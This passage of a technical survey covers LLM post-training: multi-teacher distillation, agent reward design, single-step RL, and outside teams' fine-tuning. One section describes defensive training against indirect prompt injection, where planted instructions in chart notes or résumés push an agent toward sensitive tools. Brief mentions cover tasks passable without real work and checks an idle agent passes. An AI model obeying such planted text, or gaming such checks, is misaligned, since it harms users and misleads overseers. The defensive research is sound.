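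On the full-size MiMo-V2-Flash, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the best teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the score rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, below the teacher's 51.7. The creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The best teacher for that test was the student's own starting version.

NVIDIA ran two rounds of distillation for Ultra. After the first, it trained additional specialists from the improved student, then distilled them together with the earlier ones. The table follows the model from SFT through the mixed RLVR stage and both rounds:

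| Test | SFT | RLVR | Round 1 | Round 2 | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| OmniScience (not making up answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
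| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Most of the gain came in the first round of distillation. On Terminal-Bench, the student scored higher than its teacher, and NVIDIA suspects that what the student learned from the office-work specialist helped with the benchmark's data science tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, two rounds closed only 17% of the gap.

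### Where it fails

NVIDIA developed Ultra's student and many of its specialists in parallel, with different fine-tuning data, so their reasoning styles differed. A teacher's ratings are less reliable when an answer is in an unfamiliar style. NVIDIA therefore warmed up the student by fine-tuning it very lightly on data from the teachers' own training. After distillation, the student scored 46.7 on GDPval with the warm-up and 35.3 without it. On BrowseComp, it scored 44.4 with the warm-up and 33.0 without it.

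These differences make it harder to tell how much distillation contributed. Distillation without the warm-up raised the GDPval score by 6.4 points, while the two together raised it by 17.8. NVIDIA's comparison doesn't include a score after the warm-up but before distillation, so some of the 11.4-point difference may come from ordinary imitation during the warm-up.

On Humanity's Last Exam the warm-up made almost no difference, 26.7 against 26.3. NVIDIA attributes this to how the reasoning teacher had improved. The teacher began as a copy of the student, then went through large-scale fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning. Most of the fine-tuning examples contained reasoning by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student had never been trained on them. MOPD works best when the student already takes good actions some of the time, such as calling a tool or admitting uncertainty at the right point,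 and the teacher's ratings only have to favour those actions. If the student hardly ever starts on the right line of reasoning, the teacher has nothing useful to rate.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) supports part of this account with an experiment on invented tasks. Students learned from one teacher that had mastered a procedure and from another that had learned additional facts. All four students went from near zero to above 95% accuracy on the procedure, but none got past about 30% when the answers depended on the facts. The teacher assigned high probability to the right digits, while the student spread its probability over several candidates that it couldn't distinguish. Penalizing a wrong digit gives the student little information about which other digit is right. Humanity's Last Exam requires both specialist knowledge and long reasoning, so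 missing facts could account for some of Ultra's shortfall, but NVIDIA did not separate the two.

### One token or the whole vocabulary?

DeepSeek computes the divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because estimates based only on the token that the student wrote are noisy and often make training unstable. Storing the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position would be impractical, so DeepSeek stores the output of the teacher's last hidden layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. Solar Open 2 also uses the full vocabulary.

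NVIDIA found the opposite in preliminary experiments. Matching the teacher's whole distribution, or its most likely tokens, never beat the one-token estimate and did consistently worse on some agent tasks. NVIDIA suspects that the teacher's full distribution is unreliable in contexts the teacher would never have reached itself, so matching all of it also copies noise. Neither developer published a comparison that would settle the question, and the two used different students, teachers and warm-ups.

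Using only the teacher's top few tokens takes less compute than the full sum, but it can make the student much worse. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student that averaged 41.3 on three mathematics tests. Forward KL restricted to the teacher's top tokens reduced this average to 1.4, while the one-token estimate raised it to 46.8. *Micius-Flash* also describes forward KL over the top 32 tokens, but it groups all the remaining probability into a 33rd category, so the student is not rewarded for lowering the total probability of tokens outside the list.

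The one-token estimate has its own weakness, which is that its penalties have no limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the advantage is −13.1. A few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues tried capping these penalties, which raised the average to 47.9, and ignoring the tokens, which gave 47.7. Their own method reached 49.9. It keeps a token's usual advantage with probability π_T/π, the teacher's probability divided by the student's, or always if the teacher's is at least as high. If the teacher gives a token 0.05 and the student gives it 0.50, the advantage has a 10% chance of being kept. When it isn't kept, the student learns from the teacher's top tokens at that position instead. The student is also trained to continue answers that the teacher has begun.

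Choosing the wrong estimator of KL divergence can ruin a distillation run. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do, with a 27-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student settled on a single form of answer, and the share of answers in that form that compiled fell from 10.7% to 2.0%, compared with 21.9% for the teacher. The run used −(ρ − log ρ − 1) as the advantage, where ρ is the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's. The expression in parentheses is a sound estimator of KL divergence, and GRPO uses it in its penalty, but its negative can never be a positive advantage. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.60 and the student gave it 0.20, the token would get −0.90, whereas log ρ would give it +1.10. This probably contributed to the collapse, so the result is weak evidence against distillation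 itself.

### Nemotron 3.5's two stages and frozen self-teacher

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA avoided Ultra's mismatch between student and teachers by starting most of the specialists from the student's own checkpoint. A different problem remained: some benchmarks peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined, while others were still improving. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes how NVIDIA divided the distillation in two, giving each teacher a share of the prompts:

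| Teacher | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Chat and alignment | 20% | 30% |
| Tools for images | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | – | 20% |
| Video | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

The last teacher is a frozen copy of the student from the start of the stage. The two models are identical at first, so all the advantages are zero. Once training on other prompts changes how the student answers these ones, the frozen copy pulls it back toward its earlier behaviour. The copy serves the same purpose as the reference model in InstructGPT's KL penalty, but only on chosen prompts. In the second stage, these included the agent and reasoning tasks, whose own teachers NVIDIA had stopped using to keep the student from overshooting. Xiaomi uses a similar anchor in MiMo-V2.5, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*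 (2026).

NVIDIA also limited the penalties in stage 2 by replacing the teacher with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.50, the blended probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.41, and the advantage shrinks from −2.30 to −0.20. With the blend, the advantage can never fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22. If the teacher gives a token 0.60 and the student gives it 0.20, the advantage shrinks much less, from +1.10 to +0.34.

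The two stages used about 56,000 rollouts (30 steps with 512 prompts and 40 with 1,024), whereas the 120 steps of reinforcement learning before them used almost a million. The finished model, 3.5 Super, beats the much larger Ultra 51.8 to 49.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, and 31.8 to 29.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. It trails Ultra 70.9 to 82.9 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Ultra had a specialist for following instructions and 3.5 Super did not, which may explain part of that gap. These scores also reflect a newer base model and new data, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation.

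### Who does without it

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes one joint stage of reinforcement learning, with no separate specialists to merge. Qwen3's largest models and Olmo 3 were also trained without merging specialists. All three date from 2025, before MiMo-V2-Flash had shown that the method works at scale, so their developers did not necessarily consider and reject it. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), with 2.8 trillion parameters, again highlights reinforcement learning in post-training, but this is consistent with either approach because specialists are also trained with reinforcement learning.

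NVIDIA left MOPD out of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a text-only model with 30 billion parameters that went through a single stage of fine-tuning and then RLVR. NVIDIA gives no reason beyond calling the pipeline lighter. A developer with only a few domains has less to gain from specialists, but still has to train and run every teacher as well as the student. Long agent tasks also slow training, because a batch that mixes them with quick questions spends much of its time waiting for the long tasks to finish. For most of Ultra's agent tasks, NVIDIA had the student write one turn instead of the whole attempt.

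*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that specialists from the same base model can be merged without distillation training. Each specialist is run on a few hundred of its own answers, and a formula then computes, for each layer, the weights whose output comes closest to every specialist's output on that specialist's text. For a layer with a single weight, set to 2 in one specialist and 4 in another, the merged weight would be (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 2.5 if the first specialist's mean squared input were three times the second's. The merged model was more accurate on average than either of the two specialists it came from. Plain averaging had closed only a third of the gap in Xiaomi's test, but it doesn't account for how each specialist uses its weights. The formula can't combine models of different sizes or designs, and merging two specialists is much easier than merging ten.

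### Learning from another company's model

In news reports, "distillation" often means training a model on answers collected from a competitor's model, which requires only the text of those answers. MOPD also requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes, which in practice usually means access to the teacher's weights and a shared vocabulary. Ma and colleagues also found that training was stable only when the teachers had the same origin as the student. The teachers in the pipelines described here are therefore the developer's own models.

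Other companies' models still contribute earlier, through the fine-tuning data. Ultra's reasoning teacher was fine-tuned on about 545,000 mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Kimi K3 generated the examples that introduced Nemotron 3.5 Super to its shorter mode of reasoning. Ultra's student then learned from the reasoning teacher, so a single pipeline can use both kinds of distillation, one after the other.

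## How are agents rewarded on long tasks?

Many of the specialists that developers merge into one model are agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a command line or a search engine. An agent may write a command and read the result hundreds of times before anything checks its work, whereas a chatbot's rollout ends after one answer. The agent's reward is often a single pass or fail, which the training algorithm has to spread over every step.

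### Environments and harnesses

A developer can train a model on a mathematics problem with little more than a prompt and a reference answer. Training an agent also requires something for it to act on, such as files, a database or the web, tools for reaching it, and a rule for scoring the outcome. Together with the task, these make up an environment.

Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes how MiniMax builds programming environments from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The pipeline starts with code changes that projects have accepted and that include tests. An agent sets up a container, an isolated copy of the project with everything needed to run it. The pipeline then picks out the tests that fail before the change and pass after it. MiniMax creates more tasks from the same projects by inserting bugs or combining several changes into one.

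The harness is the software that links the model to its tools. It lists the available tools, runs the model's calls, and adds the results to the context. Harnesses differ in their tool names and formats, and a policy trained with only one may do worse with others. NVIDIA therefore trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* with a variety of harnesses. MiniMax built its training system to accept any harness that uses standard protocols (*Forge*, 2026).

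*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open-weight models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. For two of that model's specialists, the K2 team randomized the names of tools and their parameters, and the wording of the instructions. All rollouts in a group got the same version, so no rollout could beat the group's average just because its interface was easier to use.

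On long agent tasks, a rollout contains a lot of text that the policy did not write. In K2-Horizon's search specialist, about 84% of each rollout consisted of tool results. The K2 team excludes these tokens from the update, so training changes only the probabilities of the policy's own reasoning and tool calls.

### A software engineering rollout

NVIDIA trained Ultra's software specialist in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on agent data, reinforcement learning on single steps, and reinforcement learning on whole tasks. In the last stage, a rollout goes as follows:

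1. The policy receives a task in a code repository from which NVIDIA has removed the real solution.
2. It issues commands over as many as 200 turns, each consisting of one response by the model and the tool results that follow. The length limit is 192,000 tokens, so a rollout that used all its turns would average fewer than 1,000 tokens per turn.
3. When the policy has finished its patch, a verifier runs hidden tests and assigns a reward for passing or failing.
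4. GRPO compares the result with those of other rollouts on the same task.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a successful rollout spent thirty turns searching the wrong files, the update makes those turns more likely too. If a failed rollout found the bug but made a typo in the fix, the update discourages the steps that found the bug along with the typo. Useful steps should appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, but with hundreds of steps per rollout, it takes many samples for the difference to show.

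NVIDIA made two corrections. First, it excluded unfinished rollouts from the loss, whether they reached the turn limit or ran out of time, as it did with Nemotron 3 Nano's truncated answers. The drawback is that the policy gets no direct penalty for working too slowly. Second, NVIDIA gave malformed reasoning and tool calls a separate negative advantage, so training makes a malformed call less likely even when it reinforces the rest of a successful rollout.

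When a rollout reaches the length limit, the K2 team still counts its reward towards the group's average but excludes its tokens from the loss. For example, in a group of four with one success, two failures and one cut-off rollout that scored 0, the success gets an advantage of +1.73. It would get +1.41 if the cut-off rollout were left out of the average.

If a tool server crashes during a rollout, the K2 team discards the whole group of rollouts. Scoring the crashed rollout as 0 would penalize the policy for an infrastructure fault. Dropping only that rollout would bias the remaining sample against long rollouts with many tool calls, which crash more often.

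Developers must also choose how much a long rollout should count. The K2 team averages the loss over the policy's tokens in each rollout so that one very long attempt cannot dominate an update. Dr. GRPO had removed this division by length because it favors long wrong answers, a side effect the K2 team accepted.

Ultra's software specialist scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The general model scored 65.8% before distillation and 71.7% after. The specialist's score reflects all three of its training stages, so it does not show how much the final stage contributed.

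### Training on single steps

Generating whole rollouts takes a lot of compute. A group of 16 rollouts with 200 turns each takes 3,200 turns to produce 16 rewards. *PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, describes a less compute-intensive method that NVIDIA used for both Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. It starts from recordings of a capable agent completing tasks. During training, the policy receives a recording up to some point as context and generates only the next action, so each rollout in a group takes one turn.

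The simplest version picks turns at random and rewards the policy only if its action exactly matches the recorded one. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service with tools, the trained policy scored 57.3, slightly worse than the 58.4 from supervised fine-tuning on the same recordings. The researchers found two reasons. At 71% of randomly chosen turns, the policy's attempts all succeeded or all failed, which gave GRPO no training signal. Exact matching also rejected actions that would have worked equally well, such as a search query worded differently but with the same meaning.

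PivotRL corrects both faults. Before training, the starting policy tries each recorded turn several times. PivotRL keeps only the turns, called pivots, where some attempts succeed, others fail, and the average reward is below a set threshold. During training, a verifier accepts any action that would work at that point. Depending on the task, the verifier may be a format check, a rule for equivalent actions or a small LLM judge. The τ²-Bench score was 59.7 with the looser verifier alone and 63.8 when turns were also selected.

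The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately for four kinds of task and compared the results with fine-tuning on the same recordings:

| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuning | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

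PivotRL scored higher than fine-tuning on three tests but almost 5 points lower on software repair. Its larger advantage was in preserving the model's other abilities. On eight tests of skills unrelated to the training, such as mathematics and translation, fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points, while PivotRL left them almost unchanged. For example, fine-tuning on command-line tasks lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 86.0 to 21.6, but PivotRL training on the same tasks lowered it only to 82.9.

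A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that acceptable actions have a combined probability p at some turn, the reward is 1 for any of them and 0 otherwise, and a KL penalty has weight β. The best policy then gives them a combined probability of

q = p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

and keeps the proportions among them as they were. With β = 1, two acceptable commands with probabilities of 15% and 5% rise to about 30% and 10%. All other actions shrink by the same factor, so their order is also unchanged. Fine-tuning instead raises only the recorded command and can lower the other one, even though it works just as well. The formula describes an ideal policy at one turn and not a real training run, but the small losses on unrelated tests are consistent with it.

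PivotRL matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning on whole software tasks, using about a quarter as many turns and less than a fifth of the time. But it needs recordings from a capable agent, whereas training on whole tasks needs only the environments. Because the policy always continues from the recorded agent's work, it gets no practice at recovering from its own earlier mistakes. The verifier also checks only whether the next action is reasonable, not whether the task eventually succeeds. NVIDIA trained Ultra's software specialist on whole tasks after PivotRL, which suggests that it expected training on single steps to miss something.

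Pivots also stop being useful as the policy improves. For Ultra's command-line specialist, whose tasks could last up to an hour, NVIDIA retested the recorded turns whenever accuracy stopped rising.

The effect of PivotRL is hard to isolate at a larger scale. Nemotron 3 Super's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during the training stage that included PivotRL, but that stage also trained the model on reasoning and chat.

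### Rewards and penalties in K2-Horizon

The K2 team trained the five specialists for its largest model on complete rollouts. Each had its own reward and settings:

| Specialist | Source of reward | Prompts × rollouts | Context limit | Tool-call penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | LLM judge inspects the submitted files | 64 × 32 | 128k | 0.3 and 0.05, all rollouts |
| Tool use | Program checks the final database; LLM judge | 16 × 128 | 128k | 0.3 and 0.1, correct rollouts only |
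| Search | LLM judge compares the answer with a reference | 64 × 32 | 96k | 0.3 and 0.1, correct rollouts only |
| Reasoning | Rules; LLM judge | 64 × 16 | 64k | – |
| Instruction following | Constraint checks; LLM judge | 128 × 8 | 128k | – |

The rewards for knowledge work and tool use are graded. For example, an agent that books the right flight but doesn't record the passenger's seat preference can earn part of the reward. Graded rewards also make it less likely that all the rollouts in a group will tie, which matters when each rollout takes a lot of compute.

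The penalties are for malformed calls, calls to tools that don't exist, and repeated calls. The larger value is probably for the first two kinds and the smaller one for repetition. This fits the results for the knowledge-work specialist, which made a malformed call or named a nonexistent tool in 32.2% of its rollouts at the start of training. A penalty of 0.3 on each of those rollouts would lower the average reward by 9.7 points, and the measured drop from all penalties was 10.4 points.

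If the penalty applies only to correct rollouts, a success with faults still earns more than a failure without them. Applying it to all rollouts also separates failures with faults from those without, which gives the policy a training signal when no rollout succeeds. Either way, the K2 team's penalty lowers the reward for the whole rollout, including its good steps, whereas NVIDIA's negative advantage targets faults more precisely by affecting only the faulty tokens.

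Penalties can also make a model's improvement on tasks look larger than it is. The knowledge-work specialist's reward, which is its task score minus penalties, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. The task score alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the gain in reward came from avoiding penalties. Invalid calls had almost disappeared within 30 steps. The specialist still improved substantially on the tasks, and the share of problems it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%.

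The search specialist's progress is less certain. Its average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this excludes rollouts that reached the 96,000-token limit, whose share grew from 14.3% to 22.4%. If those rollouts are counted as failures, the score barely changes, from 47.6% before training to 47.9% after. Long search results were using up the context. For Ultra's search specialist, NVIDIA addressed this with supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the agent discards earlier results when its context fills up.

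The K2 team then merged the specialists' weights in a few minutes, without distillation. Ordinary averaging over five specialists would shrink a change that only one of them made to a fifth of its size. For most parameters, the team instead averaged only over the specialists that had changed that parameter. It used a more elaborate method for the parameters that process every token. On GDPval, a test of office work, the starting model scored 45.2, the specialist 58.7 and the merged model 59.3. On a test of customer service in banking, the merged model kept less of the gain, scoring 19.5 compared with 11.0 for the starting model and 24.0 for the specialist.

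### Ignoring instructions planted in tool results

An agent also reads text that its user did not write, such as web pages and support tickets. An attacker can hide instructions to the agent in this text, which is called indirect prompt injection. Ultra's agentic safety specialist learned to ignore such instructions.

In each training task, the user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to read something, such as a patient's chart notes or a job applicant's résumé. The text contains a planted instruction to use a different, sensitive tool. For an agent summarizing chart notes, the instruction might be to change the patient's record. These attacks cover unauthorized actions, altered data, denial of service and data theft.

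NVIDIA generated the attacks automatically by having Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each planted instruction until the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that worked. During training, a program counts an attack as successful only if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments.

This check needs no judge because the harness records every tool call, but it is narrow. An agent that does nothing passes it, so the reward also has to depend on completing the user's task. An agent that obeys the planted instruction but changes one argument might also pass. Attacks that work on Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, may be too easy for a specialist with 550 billion to learn much from.

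### Time and compute

At Microsoft AI, the median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering. To avoid waiting for the slowest tasks, the K2 team lets its agents keep working while the weights change, so a single rollout may come from several versions of the policy. It drops any rollout containing tokens from a version more than five updates old. NVIDIA had a small part of Ultra's network draft five tokens at a time for the full model to check, which sped up rollouts by a factor of 1.46, with the largest gains on the longest rollouts.

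Long rollouts also leave more time for something to break. In Ultra's reinforcement learning, 56% of software failures came from the programs that generate the model's text, and 36% came from tool calls and sandboxes, the isolated machines where agents run commands.

The largest run of this kind with published details is for MiniMax M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes the training system, which handles contexts of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 processors. MiniMax's announcement of M4 reports using on the order of a million sandboxes. MiniMax kept CISPO as the training algorithm, trained specialist models in 28 domains and merged them.

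Reinforcement learning for M4 used 20% as much compute as pretraining, compared with less than 2% for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning and evaluation together account for 30–40% of MiniMax's research and development compute. MiniMax plans to raise the 20% to 50%, according to *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026), a Chinese review of the model.

M4 was not yet an open-weight model in early December 2026. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean summary dated December 4, notes that MiniMax had published a technical report and promised the weights, but had not yet released them or a licence.

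## What happens when outside teams train a released model further?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other teams can train it further without paying for the earlier stages. They usually start with an instruction-tuned version, which already follows requests and calls tools. They choose tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and then run GRPO or one of its variants. The checks supply the reward, so these teams collect no new human comparisons.

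Small teams often freeze the original weights and train a much smaller set of added ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B might be 4,096 × 16 and A 16 × 4,096. Training then changes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% as many. This saves a lot of memory, and the team can store the added weights in a small separate file.

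### Open tools and scarce tasks

Outside teams can do most of this work with free software. Hugging Face's TRL and ByteDance's veRL run the training. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* describes OpenEnv, a shared interface meant to let one environment work with several training libraries. Some developers also publish training recipes with their weights. According to Deutscher's *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (2026), Reflection AI did so for Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, and added tools for measuring what customization changes.

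One person can now run a whole pipeline. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri took the 1-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning within weeks, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised GSM8K accuracy from 37% to 72%.

Tasks are harder to find than software. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that pretraining uses documents, which people had been putting online for decades, while reinforcement learning uses tasks. A task needs an environment to act in, a stated intent, tools and a grader, and people rarely record all four. Software development comes closest, because programmers save old versions of their projects along with bug reports and tests.

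Most of the raw material for software-repair tasks is unusable. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, started with about 90,000 code changes from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 of these had been accepted, were linked to a bug report and modified a test. About 80% of those would not run, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI then hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for unclear instructions, unfair tests or other faults. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too.

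Many teams therefore have a language model write the tasks. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to generate command-line tasks, each with its own files and tests, and released 13,565 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 76.4% of the tasks for tests too weak to ensure a correct solution and 10.9% for revealing the answer in their starting files. The same model then repaired the tasks it could.

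The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on these tasks without fine-tuning it first, using a GRPO variant with 32 rollouts per task. Training took one to two days on eight H100 servers and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 20.5% to 29.6%. Ivison and colleagues also ran the same recipe on 12 other public task sets. The worst set lowered the score to 15.9%. The best raised it to 28.8%, which is too close to Tmax's 29.6% to tell them apart, since the margins of error are almost 2 points. The set from *SETA* (2026), one of the 12, has more than 4,500 environments and raised the score to 26.5%.

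Training on fewer, better tasks can produce larger gains than training on more tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes training the same Qwen models on only the 30% or so of Tmax tasks that passed a filter. The gains from reinforcement learning were 30% larger on average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 106% larger on an easier version. That work inspired Tmax's check-and-repair step, so the difference may be smaller with the repaired tasks.

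### DaisyRose-27B and SWE-2

Companies with larger budgets build private task sets. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (November 2026) describes how the company trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on just 1,200 tasks. RadixArk and a partner, Eigent AI, wrote thousands of candidate tasks in software, science, machine learning and other fields. They ran the original model on each task, redesigned the task to bring out a mistake the model makes, and adjusted it until the model solved it only sometimes. They also read the model's attempts and fixed or removed any task the model could pass without doing the work.

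Each task chains several problems together. An attempt could last an hour and a half and include more than 100 tool calls, so 128 of the 144 H200 GPUs generated rollouts and only 16 updated the weights. The run took 18 days, or about 63,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what DeepSeek used for R1 after pretraining. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a much harder version of the test, the score rose from 5.6% to 12.0%.

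Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a far larger case. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, further trained Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning on programming. This raised the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1 Main from 44.2% to 50.0%.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | DaisyRose-27B | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
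| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6 | 12.0 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | – | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software) | 42.2 | 46.2 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (software) | – | – | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 (software repair) | 91.3 | 94.7 | – | – |
| IFBench (instructions) | 79.5 | 82.4 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 89.2 | 90.7 | – | – |
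| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 33.9 | 34.3 | – | – |

FrontierCode is Cognition's own test. It has only 100 tasks, so the gain is about six tasks. Gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points on the three other tests make the FrontierCode gain more believable. DaisyRose more than doubled its score on its target benchmark, but it still fails 88% of those tasks, and its other gains are much smaller.

SWE-2's reward also includes the cost of an attempt:

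R = S − λ · C

S is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, C is its cost, and λ is a penalty per dollar that depends on how much effort the user asked for. Cognition set each λ from the starting model's own trade-off between cost and success. Suppose that, at the low-effort setting, spending another dollar per task would raise the starting model's success rate by 5 percentage points. With λ at 0.05 per dollar, that dollar adds 0.05 to the average success and subtracts a penalty of 0.05, so the policy gains nothing just by spending more or less. To raise its reward, it has to solve more tasks for the same money or the same tasks for less.

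This let Cognition train every effort level in one run. According to Cognition, Moonshot had trained a separate K3 specialist for each combination of domain and effort level, then merged them with multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

### Marin's open effort

Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena, works in public and trains its own base models. Its October 2026 release, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. Feuer (2026) explains in *Post-Training in the Open* that many newer companies buy closed task sets from brokers and hire engineers to build private training software. Marin instead adapted open tools, including SkyRL for reinforcement learning and Harbor for running agents.

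Marin also published its failures. The team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and the released one descends from a chain of 14 models that combined fine-tuning, RLVR, preference training and weight merging. Most of the checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks, which companies rarely reveal in launch posts. Marin estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. It ranked slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS across the project's benchmarks, but the margin was well within the statistical noise.

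Outside teams can improve one skill of a strong released model fairly cheaply, but a complete pipeline is getting harder to afford. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares this to the start of 2023, when pretraining was becoming unaffordable. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists open-source environments among the field's most neglected research questions.

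### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after training does not prove that the reward taught the model anything. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose every time:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The policy's own most common answer | 27.1 |
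| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues found that GRPO's clipping makes training with random rewards favour whatever the model already does often. Without clipping, the effects should cancel out, because random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally often. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous probability, a token at 90% is stopped from falling much below 72%, but its rise is never clipped because the upper limit would be 108%. A token at 1% is held back as soon as it passes 1.2%. Qwen2.5-Math already often reasoned by writing code without running it. The share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%, and those answers were presumably right more often.

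The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Gupta and Joshi add that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized results, and argue that some of the papers understated them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found one way this can happen. Qwen's base models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat layout. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of the apparent gain from training was only a return to the score it gets without that layout.

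Wu and colleagues' main explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

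They then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, such as sums of nested fractions and powers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's arithmetic. They believed random rewards had mostly helped Qwen recall memorized answers.

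That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also got gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They used checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, saved at different points before any instruction tuning. One came from the end of the main pretraining. Another came 5 billion tokens later, after the developer had switched to a more carefully chosen mixture of data. Both learned from exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards, through LoRA weights, in 16 runs each:

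| Answers written by | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best run ended at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
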